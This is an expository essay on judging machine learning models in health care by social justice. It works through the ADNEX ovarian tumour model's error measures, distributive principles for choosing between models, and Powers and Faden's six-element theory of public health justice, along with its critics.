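# Social justice as a framework for the ethics of machine learning in health

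## What it means to judge machine learning in health by social justice

A machine learning model is a program that learns patterns from past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. In health care the case is usually a patient, and the prediction may concern a disease, a hospital stay or a future bill. One can assess such a model by what it does to each patient, or more widely by how its benefits and mistakes fall on different social groups, such as women and men, or the poor and the well-off. The wider assessment uses social justice as its standard, which means judging institutions by how they shape the well-being, advantage and power of people in different social positions.

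Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, explicitly adopt this standard. They accept that researchers building ethical models can start from the principles of bioethics. But bioethicists designed those principles for clinical care, and Chen and colleagues think few people have worked out how to apply them when building a model. Knowing what a model produces and how people measure its errors helps explain why this might matter.

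### From a patient's record to a decision

A woman awaiting surgery for an ovarian tumour needs an advanced operation if the tumour is malignant, but a conservative one is enough if it is benign. A model named ADNEX estimates the probability of malignancy before the operation. Its developers used training data on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Each patient's record contains inputs, such as age or a laboratory result, and an outcome, here whether the tumour proved malignant. During training, a computer adjusts the model until the inputs predict the outcome as well as possible. For a new patient, whose outcome is not yet known, the model uses the inputs to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1.

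Whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on what the hospital records, but many other outcomes do. Diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing, as Chen and colleagues point out, and hospitals have reasons to enter too many or too few of them. Developers often have to predict a recorded quantity, called a proxy outcome, instead of the thing that matters, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's need for it. A model can predict the cost very well and still get the need wrong.

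To act on the score, clinicians need a threshold at or above which patients get the intervention. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX to explain what clinicians accept when they choose one. The usual recommendation is 10%. A surgeon who follows it accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and so treats the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of operating needlessly on a benign one. Clinicians from several countries who discussed the matter considered thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two) reasonable. Data cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how bad each kind of mistake is.

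Researchers later tried ADNEX on 894 other women, recruited between 2015 and 2019. At the 10% threshold the counts came out as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score of 10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags (164 of 460, or 36%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition (414 of 578, or 72%). A woman with cancer has most reason to care about sensitivity, while a woman who has just heard that she is at high risk will want to know the positive predictive value.

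Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 20%, for example, about one in five should have the disease. The table cannot show this because it records only whether each woman's score fell above or below the threshold. Using the scores themselves, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, which for the women in the table means 434 cancers rather than the predicted total of roughly 353. The model still ranked patients well. A randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one 91% of the time, which corresponds to an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.91. A model can therefore put patients in nearly the right order and still understate the risk for most of them.

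A model can also have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in two groups with different rates of disease, yet a flagged tumour will be more likely to be malignant in the group with more disease. Suppose ADNEX kept its sensitivity and false positive rate in a population where 10% of tumours were malignant, rather than 49% as in the study. Its positive predictive value would drop from 72% to about 23%, because benign tumours would outnumber malignant ones by nine to one.

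All the figures so far are averages over everyone in the study, so they can hide differences between groups. An overall sensitivity of 95% could come from 99% in one half of the women with cancer and about 92% in the other. Computing the same measures for each group would reveal such differences. Van Calster and colleagues plot calibration separately by menopausal status, and Chen and colleagues give the example of comparing true positive rates in rural and urban populations. Group fairness requires some such measure to be equal, or suitably patterned, across groups. Individual fairness, a competing criterion, requires similar predictions or decisions for people who are similar in relevant respects.

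### Principles for patients and principles for populations

Medicine had an ethical vocabulary long before it had machine learning. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook first published in 1979, Beauchamp and Childress defend four broad principles. Respect for autonomy means giving weight to a person's considered choices. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, and non-maleficence means doing no harm, whether by act or by omission. Justice means distributing benefits, risks and costs equitably. Beauchamp leaned towards judging actions by their consequences and Childress towards rules of duty, but they noticed while teaching together that both could endorse the same principles. They don't rank the four in advance, so other considerations can outweigh any of them in a particular case.

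They wrote in the setting of clinical care and research on individuals. In the same years, Beauchamp was drafting *The Belmont Report* (1979), in which a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects after a series of abuses. The commission defined medical practice as work "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client", and research as work aimed at general knowledge. It gave much of its attention to protecting research participants through informed consent and a weighing of risks.

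The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* explains that clinicians look after individual patients, whereas public health officials try to improve the health of populations and usually need the powers of government to do it. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025), in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, add that policymakers and community leaders make public health decisions on everyone's behalf, while clinical decisions are made by a doctor and a patient. Between 1962 and 1994, for example, Japan vaccinated children against seasonal influenza explicitly to protect the elderly rather than the children themselves. Defenders of this policy have to explain why one group may bear a small risk for another. They might argue that it spreads the burden of disease more fairly across the population.

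The contrast has limits. Beauchamp and Childress reject the charge that their principles enshrine individualism, and they discuss quarantine at some length as a case where public health can override personal freedom. Childress also helped write a widely used definition of public health, repeated in *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*, that puts the entire population ahead of individuals. The Belmont commission, too, clearly considered groups when it discussed justice. It recalled that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries poor ward patients bore the burdens of research while private patients enjoyed most of the benefits, and that the Tuskegee syphilis study withheld effective treatment from disadvantaged rural Black men. The commission listed five accepted formulas for distribution (equal shares, need, effort, contribution to society and merit)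 but left open the hardest question, which was how to choose among them.

Using a health model is partly like clinical care and partly like public health. Its score appears next to one patient's name, and a doctor may discuss it with that patient. But the developers chose the outcome and the hospital set the threshold once for everybody. If a hospital moved the ADNEX threshold from 10% to 40%, some women would get a different operation, and no surgeon would have made that decision about any one of them. In this respect, adopting a model is much like adopting a public health policy, which seems to me the best reason to borrow the ethics of public health. Chen and colleagues do so, keeping beneficence and non-maleficence but applying them mainly to groups of patients.

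### Who gets what, and which groups count

Judging a model by social justice means asking how it distributes benefits and burdens, and among which groups. This is the concern of distributive justice. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2022) separates problems of allocation, where a model helps distribute goods such as vaccines or organs, from problems of performance, where the good is the model's accuracy, as in diagnosis. The paper cites image classifiers that matched dermatologists overall but were less accurate at detecting melanoma on dark skin. Patients with dark skin therefore benefited less from the technology, even though nothing was rationed.

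The choice of groups matters because an average can hide the people who most need attention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, donors used average national income to decide which countries could receive aid for lifesaving vaccines. In middle-income countries with large inequalities, the average hid poor populations who were unlikely to get the vaccines without that aid. One can divide a population in endless ways, but Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, compare only socially salient groups, such as those defined by gender or race, where membership plausibly has some causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. Even for these groups, the data may be missing. Chen and colleagues note that Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, so researchers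 cannot use those databases to study racial gaps.

A health inequality is any difference in health, while a health inequity is a difference that is unjust. Whether a difference is unjust cannot be determined from its size alone. That judgment requires a theory of justice, such as the one the philosophers Madison Powers and Ruth Faden built for public health. Many such theories emphasize structural injustice, which is unfair disadvantage that arises from the way institutions and social practices work together, often with no single wrongdoer.

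The same error can raise different questions under individual-level and group-level readings of social justice. For one of the 20 women whose cancer ADNEX did not flag, the individual-level question is whether she received what she was owed, or what similar patients received. The group-level question is whether ADNEX misses cancer more often in women of her social position than in other women.

### Five principles and three models

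Suppose a health authority has to choose one of three models for detecting a disease. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people who have the disease. Suppose also that all three models produce false alarms at the same rate and that early detection benefits every patient equally.

| | Found in A | Found in B | Total found | Total with cases in B weighted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
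| Model 2 | 680 | 680 | 1,360 | 1,700 |
| Model 3 | 800 | 690 | 1,490 | 1,835 |

If the authority wants to maximise the total benefit, it chooses model 1. Public health officials usually think in a similar way, trying to get as much health as they can from a limited budget. Under this principle, it doesn't matter who receives the benefit. Feng and colleagues, for example, describe a study of scarce vaccine early in an influenza outbreak, in which the optimal plan was likely to give certain subgroups none.

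Under strict equality, shares must be equal, so an authority that holds to it chooses model 2, which finds 68% in each group. But model 2 is worse than model 3 for both groups. It misses 120 more people in A and 10 more in B, and the only gain is that the two groups' rates match. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to strict equality.

Under maximin, only the worst-off group's outcome matters, and the goal is to make it as good as possible. Group B does worst or ties for worst under every model, with 600, 680 and 690 cases found, so the authority chooses model 3. It accepts the gap of 110 between the groups because no available model does better for B. Baumann and colleagues trace the principle to the political philosopher John Rawls, who defended inequalities that benefit the worst off.

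Priority also favours the worse off, without ignoring everyone else. *Prioritarianism* (2022), a book by the philosopher Richard Arneson, defines it as the view that an improvement in a person's life has more moral value the worse off that person would otherwise be. Baumann and colleagues adapt this to groups by giving extra weight to the worst-off group. If cases in B are weighted 1.5, model 3 scores highest, at 1,835. Any weight above about 1.11 is enough, because model 3 finds 100 fewer cases in A than model 1 but 90 more in B. Priority and maximin agree here, but they would disagree if a fourth model found 950 cases in A and 680 in B. Maximin would still select model 3, because it finds 10 more cases in B, while priority at a weight of 1.5 would select the fourth model, which scores 1,970.

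Sufficiency requires that everyone have enough. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces the recent literature to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who proposed a "doctrine of sufficiency" in 1987 as an alternative to economic equality. If enough means finding 65% of cases in each group, model 1 fails because it finds only 60% in B. Models 2 and 3 both pass, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since all three models pass at 60% and none passes at 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies deciding how much health is enough as the main difficulty for the view.

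Applying these principles to groups creates a problem, because Arneson defines priority for persons. If A contains some very poor patients and B some rich ones, giving extra weight to every case in B will sometimes favour the better-off patient. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) has the same problem, since it states equality, maximin, priority and sufficiency for groups in much the same way as Baumann and colleagues. How serious the problem is depends on how closely group membership tracks disadvantage.

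Health authorities face choices like this one. Infant mortality in the United States is higher among poor and minority children than among others. Some states have made reducing the racial gap a top priority, while others have aimed to improve infant survival overall, on the grounds that the same money would save more children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of just distribution probably cannot show definitively which policy is more just.

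Four kinds of system used in health care test the social justice standard, and the question of distribution arises at a different point in each. In a care-management algorithm in the United States, the problem was the predicted outcome, which was cost instead of need. An equation for estimating kidney function took the patient's race as an input. Chest X-ray classifiers work from an image, but their sensitivity differs by sex, age, race and type of insurance. Language models that triage patients read free text and can answer in words, often with no score or threshold to inspect, so even counting their errors takes some ingenuity.

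## Powers and Faden's case for social justice as the foundation of public health

The claim that social justice is the foundation of public health dates from around 1848, when reformers were turning public health into a modern movement and a profession. Krieger and Birn restated it 150 years later in *A Vision of Social Justice as the Foundation of Public Health*. They credit social movements as much as science for the worldwide fall in death rates, and they see the remaining inequalities partly as those movements' defeats. They acknowledge that the claim is "still contested".

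In "Public Health as Social Justice" (1976), Dan Beauchamp (not the co-author of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*) argued that the obstacle to public health as social justice was market justice, the belief that people deserve what they earn by their own efforts and owe others little beyond not harming them. People who think this way tend to blame illness and injury on the victim's behaviour, so they resist collective measures that would prevent both. *Just Global Health?* takes up Beauchamp's conclusion that public health "should be a way of doing justice" and extends it to inequalities between countries.

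Thirty years after Beauchamp, the legal scholar Lawrence Gostin and the philosopher Madison Powers published "What Does Social Justice Require for the Public's Health?" (2006). They saw two moral impulses in public health work, one to make people's lives better by improving their health and the other to give particular attention to the most disadvantaged.

In the same year, Powers and Ruth Faden developed these convictions into a full theory in *Social Justice: The Moral Foundations of Public Health and Health Policy*. Many writers see the central problem of public health ethics as balancing individual liberty against good health outcomes, as when a government adds fluoride to drinking water or compels people with infectious tuberculosis to accept treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Powers and Faden place that balance within a wider commitment to secure enough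 health for everyone and to narrow unjust inequalities. In their view, justice is the reason for having public health, as well as a limit on what officials may do.

### Six elements of a decent life

Powers and Faden began with a single question, which Powers gives as "Which inequalities, if any, are urgent matters of justice?" Their answer depends on an account of well-being with six core elements:

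- health, including mental health
- knowledge and understanding, which the 2006 book called reasoning
- personal security, or safety from violence and the threat of it
- personal attachments, meaning close relationships that a person can form and keep
- equal respect from other people and from institutions
- self-determination, or being able to direct one's own life

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each element had to be characteristically present in a decent human life and depend on a suitable social structure, so that people cannot secure it by their own efforts alone. For example, someone who eats well and washes carefully can still catch cholera if the city has no sewers. This dependence on social structure makes the elements a matter of justice.

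Faden and Powers (2008), in *Health inequities and social justice*, call the elements plural and irreducible, and hold that each matters morally in its own right. This rules out combining them into one score. A government that leaves a district without clean water can't justify this by pointing to the district's excellent schools, because the schools don't make up for the harm to residents' health. Public health officials should also judge their policies by more than their effects on health. A screening programme that finds more disease but humiliates the people it screens fails to respect them, and the extra diagnoses don't make up for that.

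The standard for each of the six elements is sufficiency, meaning that everyone has a strong claim to enough of it. For health, this means "enough health over a long enough life span to live a decent life". Taken alone, this standard ignores differences above the threshold. The handbook chapter *Justice and Public Health* gives the example of a threshold of 72 years of life expectancy, under which officials would have no reason to help Paraguay before Chile, even though Paraguayans die younger than Chileans.

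Sufficiency is only half of Powers and Faden's theory. How much is enough also depends on how much other people have, and on whether they can turn it into a lasting advantage over the less well-off. Suppose two groups both get enough dental care to eat and speak without pain, but one gets less than the other. If people in the worse-off group lose jobs because of bad teeth, and their children then miss out on schooling because of the lost wages, the inequality has started to compound. Powers and Faden consider inequalities of this kind deeply unjust, because over time they push people below the threshold of sufficiency and keep them there.

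This second half matters more than the word "sufficiency" suggests. Between 1967 and 1969 the epidemiologist Michael Marmot enrolled some 18,000 male civil servants in London, all with stable jobs and free health care, in the Whitehall study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health* (2008), death rates still fell with each step up the four grades of the service, and standard risk factors such as smoking and blood pressure explained no more than a third of the gradient in deaths from heart disease. If health keeps improving with every rise in rank, the data don't show where "enough" begins. Philosophers have to argue for a threshold, and much depends on whether inequalities above it do further harm.

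### How one deprivation leads to another

Powers and Faden describe "densely woven" patterns of disadvantage, in which they expect a deprivation in one element to be both a cause and a consequence of deprivations in the others. There is good evidence that such deprivations occur together, and some evidence about how one produces another. Poor health leads to lower income, less education and lower rank at work. Children who grow up in poverty more often live with violence, neglect or a depressed mother. The prolonged stress harms their early physical and cognitive development, which likely affects their later health, schooling and jobs.

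A second Whitehall study linked health to something close to self-determination. About 78% of men in the lowest grade reported little control over their work, against 9% in the highest. Over five years, the odds of developing heart disease were 1.5 times as high in the lowest grade as in the highest, and the ratio fell to 1.18 once the researchers adjusted for control at work. The economists Anne Case and Christina Paxson dispute the interpretation, arguing that health and social position early in life explain much of the difference, so a low grade may be a sign of poor health rather than a cause of it. If they are right, policymakers who apply the theory by giving clerks more control over their work would prevent less heart disease than the Whitehall figures suggest, and might do more good by spending the money on children.

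Faden and Powers derive two aims for public health from this picture. The positive aim is to improve the health of the population. The negative aim is to combat systematic disadvantage, which harms social groups with a history of bad treatment, as well as children whenever policymakers fail to give their well-being special priority. Claims to "enough" belong to individuals, but patterns of disadvantage appear between groups. Philosophers such as Iris Marion Young and Daniel Hausman have debated whether to measure individuals or groups.

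### Starting from actual injustice

John Rawls worked out his principles for an idealised society. The philosopher Norman Daniels points out that Rawls kept the problem manageable by assuming that everyone functions normally over a normal life span, so nobody in the model is ill or disabled. Powers and Faden instead start from existing inequalities and ask which are most urgent. In a review that Powers reproduces, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson praises them for this, because a theory designed for a perfect society can be a poor guide in an imperfect one.

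Powers and Faden reject "separate spheres of justice", the idea that each institution can distribute its own good by its own rule, with clinics treating people by need and schools admitting them by merit. That might work in an ideal society. But where the same families have bad schools, unsafe streets and little say in local decisions, they will arrive at the clinic sicker and recover more slowly, even if it treats everyone alike. An official guided by the theory would therefore treat a shortfall in health as more urgent when it accompanies other shortfalls, even if the illness is no worse.

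In *Structural Injustice: Power, Advantage, and Human Rights* (2019), Powers and Faden added an account of power. They argue that unequal power is fundamentally unfair because it lets some groups control the well-being of others through domination, exploitation and social exclusion. They also base human rights on the six elements, so in their account people everywhere have a right to the conditions for a decent life, and states have the first responsibility for securing that right. They believe human rights violations and unfair advantage usually occur together and make each other worse.

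In their 2019 book, Powers and Faden also think that structural injustices typically have identifiable agents who create them or keep them going. According to Powers, many theorists assume instead that these injustices grow out of largely benign social processes. One of Powers and Faden's examples is the environmental sacrifice zone, a place whose residents bear heavy pollution from activities that benefit others. Redesigning the rules would be the remedy if nobody were at fault there, but if a company lobbies to keep the rules as they are, someone also has to stop the company.

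### Refugees in Nairobi

In *Mental health and structural injustice*, Nieuwe Weme, Wanga and colleagues (2025) used Powers and Faden's theory to study mental illness among Somali and Congolese refugees in Nairobi. They drew on 69 interviews from 2022 and 2023, 45 with refugees and 24 with people who provide care, including doctors, religious leaders and traditional healers. A doctor in one of the two neighbourhoods studied saw mostly trauma-related disorders, followed by depression and anxiety.

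Much of the trouble begins with the document refugees receive when they register in Kenya. It is valid for 30 days, and they have to keep extending it until the government grants them full refugee status, which can take up to ten years. They can't apply for a work permit until then. One Congolese man who had lived in Kenya for 15 years was still waiting for a permit he had requested three years earlier. People in this position can't travel freely or take formal jobs, so they have little self-determination.

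Refugees' personal attachments suffer too. Without an identity card, they cannot buy a Kenyan SIM card, so they cannot phone relatives or use the mobile payments that 80% of the population relies on. Many had to leave school for lack of money, which limits their knowledge and understanding. Somali speakers also struggle to use public services in a language they don't know well. As for equal respect, a Congolese mother said people pushed in front of her at the water tap, and a young man said Kenyans earned more for the same work.

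Personal security is poor for both sexes, since the police stop refugees at night and take their money. Women also face sexual violence, which many do not report for fear that the authorities will discover they have no papers. All of this harms their mental health, and illness then worsens their other problems. A man who can't pay for treatment can't work, which leaves him with even less money for it.

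Nieuwe Weme and colleagues also applied Powers and Faden's four signs of an unjust structure. Its effects are asymmetric (they fall mainly on certain groups), near-inescapable, profound and pervasive. A Congolese housemaid's situation shows how the four combine. Her employer's two sons sexually harassed her, but she couldn't leave, because without her wages her children would have had to drop out of school. Counselling might ease her distress, but it would not give her another job. The researchers conclude that programmes aimed at a single factor are unlikely to have lasting results, because the other factors keep damaging the same elements of well-being.

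The study illustrates the theory more than it tests it. The team adopted the six elements when it had nearly finished collecting and coding the interviews, then sorted the material under them. The team also interviewed no poor Kenyans from the same streets as a comparison, so it can't separate the effects of refugee status from those of poverty. The theory's contribution here is mostly practical, in that it directs attention to the registration office, which a study of symptoms and trauma would probably have missed.

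### Other reasons for treating health as a matter of justice

Utilitarians value health because it contributes to welfare, which they want to maximise. A common measure of health gains is the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is. In an example from *Justice and Public Health*, an official who wants to maximise these gains would rather add five years to life expectancy in Chile, where it is already over 80, than four years for an equally large group in Bolivia, where it is under 70.

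The moral case for efficiency is that no health budget can meet every need, so inefficient spending leaves people ill who might have been well. Powers and Faden can accept much of this argument, since improving the health of the population is one of their two aims, but they object to making it the only aim. Disadvantaged people are often harder to reach and slower to recover, so an official who prioritizes the cheapest health gains will tend to pass them over, which adds to their disadvantage.

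But Powers and Faden's own theory still faces the problem of efficiency. Officials who cannot bring everyone up to the threshold have to choose between lifting as many people as possible over it, which favours those just below, and helping those furthest down, perhaps at great expense for a small gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a difficulty for sufficiency views in general. The concern with compounding disadvantage is a reason to start with people who lack several elements of well-being at once, but it doesn't settle how many easier cases an official should give up to help one of them.

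Daniels, who developed Rawls's theory for health, ties the value of health to opportunity. Illness and disability narrow the range of life plans a person could reasonably pursue in their society, and Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity protects that range. Daniels adds that Rawls's principles also happen to govern the main social causes of health, including education, income, the organisation of work and political participation. A society that followed them would therefore flatten the social gradient in health, and Daniels regards any remaining inequality as just.

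The economists Sudhir Anand and Fabienne Peter found a tension in Daniels's account. When he writes about health care, he applies fair opportunity to health directly, but doing so may also condemn the remaining inequalities that he accepts. Powers and Faden avoid this difficulty by valuing health for its own sake. They count chronic pain as a deprivation whether or not it rules out any of a person's plans.

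Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum also give health direct importance, but as a capability, a real freedom to do or be something. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes bodily health and a life of normal length. Powers and Faden measure the health that people actually have. Suppose few people visit a free clinic because the staff treat them with contempt. A capability theorist has to work out whether the people who stay away were truly able to go, whereas Powers and Faden can begin from the fact that they are ill. However, their approach also treats someone who knowingly risks their health for a sport they love as having a shortfall. Powers and Faden have to rely on self-determination, a separate element of their theory, to explain why officials should usually leave that person alone.

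Luck egalitarians consider it unjust for someone to be worse off through bad luck in their genes or upbringing, but not through free and informed choices. This view can cover more cases than theories about social causes, because it counts a disabling genetic condition as an injustice even if no institution had any part in it. The problem is that the simple version of the view also permits a hospital to turn away a lifelong smoker with treatable lung cancer if smoking was a voluntary choice.

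Few luck egalitarians accept that result. Shlomi Segall, whose application of the view to health is the most detailed, appeals to a separate duty to meet basic needs. Others would tax cigarettes and use the money to treat smokers who fall ill. The Rawlsian philosopher Johannes Kniess argues that choices made under unjust disadvantage don't make people responsible for their health. Powers and Faden have less need for such qualifications, because in their view people have a claim to enough health whether or not their past choices were prudent.

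Powers and Faden also avoid the levelling-down objection, which affects both luck egalitarians and strict egalitarians. In this century, what Anne Case and Angus Deaton call "deaths of despair" have risen among white Americans, which reduced the gap in life expectancy between white and Black Americans. Someone who thinks the gap itself is bad may have to say that the rise in deaths was good in one respect, whereas under a sufficiency standard it was only a loss.

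The six elements of Powers and Faden's theory can conflict, a weakness that these rivals largely avoid. Compulsory treatment for tuberculosis protects the health of many people by overriding the self-determination of a few, and isolation also separates patients from their families. Powers and Faden give no general ranking of the elements, so officials have to weigh them case by case. Clinicians who use Beauchamp and Childress's four principles face much the same problem.

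### How far public health should reach

Classical liberals want public health to do much less. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defends what he calls the "old" public health, which fought epidemics and pollution, against a "new" one that also takes on problems such as obesity. The philosopher Jonny Anomaly would likewise have governments concentrate on public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which are very hard to keep anyone from enjoying. Herd immunity is a public good because it protects even people who refuse the vaccine, and too few people may take the vaccine unless the government steps in. A campaign against overeating mainly benefits the people who eat less, and on this view they can decide for themselves how much to eat.

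Powers and Faden replied with the philosopher Yashar Saghai in "Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics" (2012). They reject the assumption that every liberty deserves the same presumption in its favour, and argue that John Stuart Mill, himself a defender of liberty, did not hold it. Mill put some liberties beyond the reach of the state, gave others a presumption that the state could overcome, and gave a third kind no presumption at all. On their reading, a liberty's protection depends on how much it contributes to self-determination. The freedom to sell a product on any terms contributes little, so a government that regulates it for the sake of health has no special burden of proof. Powers describes this as "taking the thumb off the liberty end of the scale".

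This is a good answer to liberals who appeal to Mill. It will not persuade libertarians who regard property rights as absolute, since they also object to the taxes that pay for sewers. It also does not justify every measure health officials might take. A tax on sugary drinks, for example, restricts only a marketplace liberty, but it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any ethical assessment of the tax is incomplete until it addresses this heavier burden on the poor.

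Many people who accept government action still worry that public health has no boundaries if it is founded on justice. Writers have called crime, war, income inequality and marketing public health problems, and each does affect health. Powers and Faden seem especially open to this objection because they tie health to five other elements of well-being and reject separate spheres of justice. Anomaly and others also worry that if everyone agrees that health is good, officials may avoid scrutiny by calling a disputed policy a health measure.

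The encyclopedia's article on public health ethics, which Faden co-wrote, replies that public health has a special stewardship over health and the causes of health that matter most strategically. Reducing violence is critical to a population's health, but that doesn't make the police a public health agency. As for scrutiny, the article notes that in 2020 the American Medical Association and 23 other organisations called climate change a public health emergency, and argues that this is unlikely to end debate about climate policy. Public health agencies more often have too little power than too much. The point about power is convincing, but "strategic" is vague enough that two officials could accept the idea of stewardship and still disagree about whether it covers housing.

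Smith and Weinstock (2018), in *Reducing Health Inequities Through Intersectoral Action*, offer a more useful way to draw the line. They object that "health in all policies", which means assessing every government policy for its effects on health, favours fairness in health over fairness in everything else. Suppose a country lets parents choose between public, private and religious schools. Children's results, and later their health, may then diverge. Yet some people consider parental choice part of fairness in education, and showing an effect on health does not give a health ministry the authority to overrule them.

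Smith and Weinstock want a general account of social justice to settle such conflicts, and they list Powers and Faden's among the candidates. It suits the purpose fairly well because health is only one of its six elements, so knowledge and self-determination matter independently of health and can be weighed against it. The theory covers justice in the whole of society, and public health agencies are responsible for only part of what it requires.

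### Health programmes in an unjust society

If health depends on so many other institutions, a health programme may be unable to deliver justice while those institutions stay as they are. *Bounded Justice and the Limits of Health Equity* (Creary, 2021) calls this problem "bounded justice". Creary argues that programmes for marginalised people usually overlook what long exclusion has already done to those people's bodies and circumstances. A programme may be fair in itself, but racism and other old injustices have damaged the conditions it depends on.

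Creary's main case is Brazil, where conditions looked favourable. Reform-minded doctors helped write a right to health into the 1988 constitution, and a 1990 law gave citizens a formal role in making health policy. In 2009 the government adopted a National Health Policy for the Black Population, whose principles included rejecting racism. Creary studied what the policy meant for people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Many patients trace the disease's presence in Brazil to the slave trade, so they could see the policy as a kind of reparation.

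The policy's results disappointed them. It never had enough money, encouraged the idea that race is a biological fact, and did not seriously involve the people it was meant for. Black Brazilians had seats on the health councils but little of the education, money or standing that would have made officials listen. Creary compares this to offering someone a seat at the table on a rotting chair. Patients were glad of the benefits they received but knew these were small compared with the civil rights they lacked.

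Baltimore had a similar experience outside health care. After Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died of a spinal injury in police custody in 2015, governments and charities spent millions of dollars on jobs, schools, transport and reducing violence. The effort faltered because of unstable political leadership, generations of segregation and poverty, and residents' deep distrust of institutions. This casts doubt on the view that acting on the social causes of health is enough.

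Both cases support a moderate version of Creary's thesis, that health programmes achieve less than their designers expect unless other reforms go with them. Creary sometimes makes the stronger claim that fairness in health is impossible until other institutions are just, which the Brazilian evidence doesn't quite show. A policy without enough money would probably have failed in a just society too, although a lack of political power may well explain why the money was missing. The patients' gratitude also suggests that a limited programme can do some good.

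Powers and Faden could accept the moderate form without changing their theory, because they also deny that justice in health can stand alone. Creary adds a warning about institutions. A health agency might adopt the theory sincerely, identify every deprivation correctly, and still control only the clinics. For distributing COVID-19 vaccines in Atlanta, Creary recommended that planners look at how local legislators had invested in each community, talk openly about racism with residents whom the community already trusted, and help people with transport. Since a vaccination campaign cannot fix food insecurity or segregation, others would have to work on those at the same time.

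## Groups or individuals: how to measure unjust inequality

A health agency that wants to reduce unjust inequality needs a way to measure it. Most researchers sort people by income, education, race or sex and compare the average health of the groups. In 1999 Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed measuring how much health varies across all the individuals in a population, without first sorting them into groups.

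To see the difference, suppose that two towns each have six residents, whose life expectancies are 60, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 80 years. In each town, three residents own their homes and three rent.

| | Owners | Tenants | Gap between group averages | Average difference between two residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 60, 70, 80 | 60, 70, 80 | 0 years | 10.7 years |
| Town 2 | 70, 80, 80 | 60, 60, 70 | 13.3 years | 10.7 years |

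The last column averages the difference in life span over all 15 possible pairs of residents. By that measure, the two towns have the same amount of inequality. But in town 1 owners and tenants live equally long on average, while in town 2 the owners live 13.3 years longer. Anyone who suspects that town 2 treats its tenants badly will want a measure that shows this gap.

### An inequality measure without groups

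Murray and his co-authors thought it was an advantage to leave the groups out. *A Problem with the Individual Approach in the WHO Health Inequality Measurement* (Asada and Hedemann, 2002) explains that Murray's team believed choosing groups in advance mixes a factual question (how unequal is health?) with a moral one (which inequalities are unjust?), and wanted to answer the factual question first.

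They proposed measuring health expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in the equivalent of full health. It measures risk, so it can be equal even when outcomes differ. WHO adopted the approach in *The World Health Report 2000* (2000), which ranked the health systems of its member states. Under the report's definition, a country where everyone had the same health expectancy would be perfectly fair with respect to health, even though people there would die at different ages.

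Nobody can observe a person's risk directly, as Gakidou, Frenk and Murray acknowledged in an essay for *Boston Review*. A child either dies or survives. WHO's statisticians therefore looked at how many children each mother had lost. Even if every child faced the same risk, some mothers would lose more children than others by chance, so the statisticians estimated how much variation chance would produce and attributed the rest to differences in risk. They then converted the risks into expected survival time during the first five years of life and calculated an index:

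equality of child survival = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|³ / (2n²√x̄)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the survival times of two children, n is the number of children and x̄ is their average survival time. An index of 1 means complete equality. Because the formula cubes each difference, large gaps count far more than small ones. If half the children in a country could expect to live all five years and the other half four years, the index would be 0.88. If the other half could expect to live only three years, the index would be 0.

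The index made up a quarter of each country's overall attainment score. WHO had suitable data from just over 60 countries and estimated the index for the rest from indicators such as poverty, education and average child mortality. These estimates relied on assumptions about social causes, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

### The case for comparing social groups

Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, denied that comparing groups prejudges the cause of a difference. If people with little schooling die younger, it doesn't follow that schooling prolongs life, but researchers know where to start looking. Researchers who have measured only the variation across individuals are left with the very general question of what distinguishes healthier people from sicker ones. To answer it, they will have to group people by some characteristic,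 so the individual approach only delays the choice of groups. Murray and his co-authors had also recommended comparing geographical areas, and the residents of an area are a group that the researcher picks in advance.

The disagreement was also ethical. Murray and his co-authors worried that studying the gap between rich and poor meant caring more about illness in a poor person than in a rich one. Braveman, Krieger and Lynch agreed that a doctor should care equally about both, but they thought officials who allocate public money should consider that disadvantaged groups have more illness and fewer means of improving their health without help. Powers and Faden's concern with compounding disadvantage supports the same conclusion.

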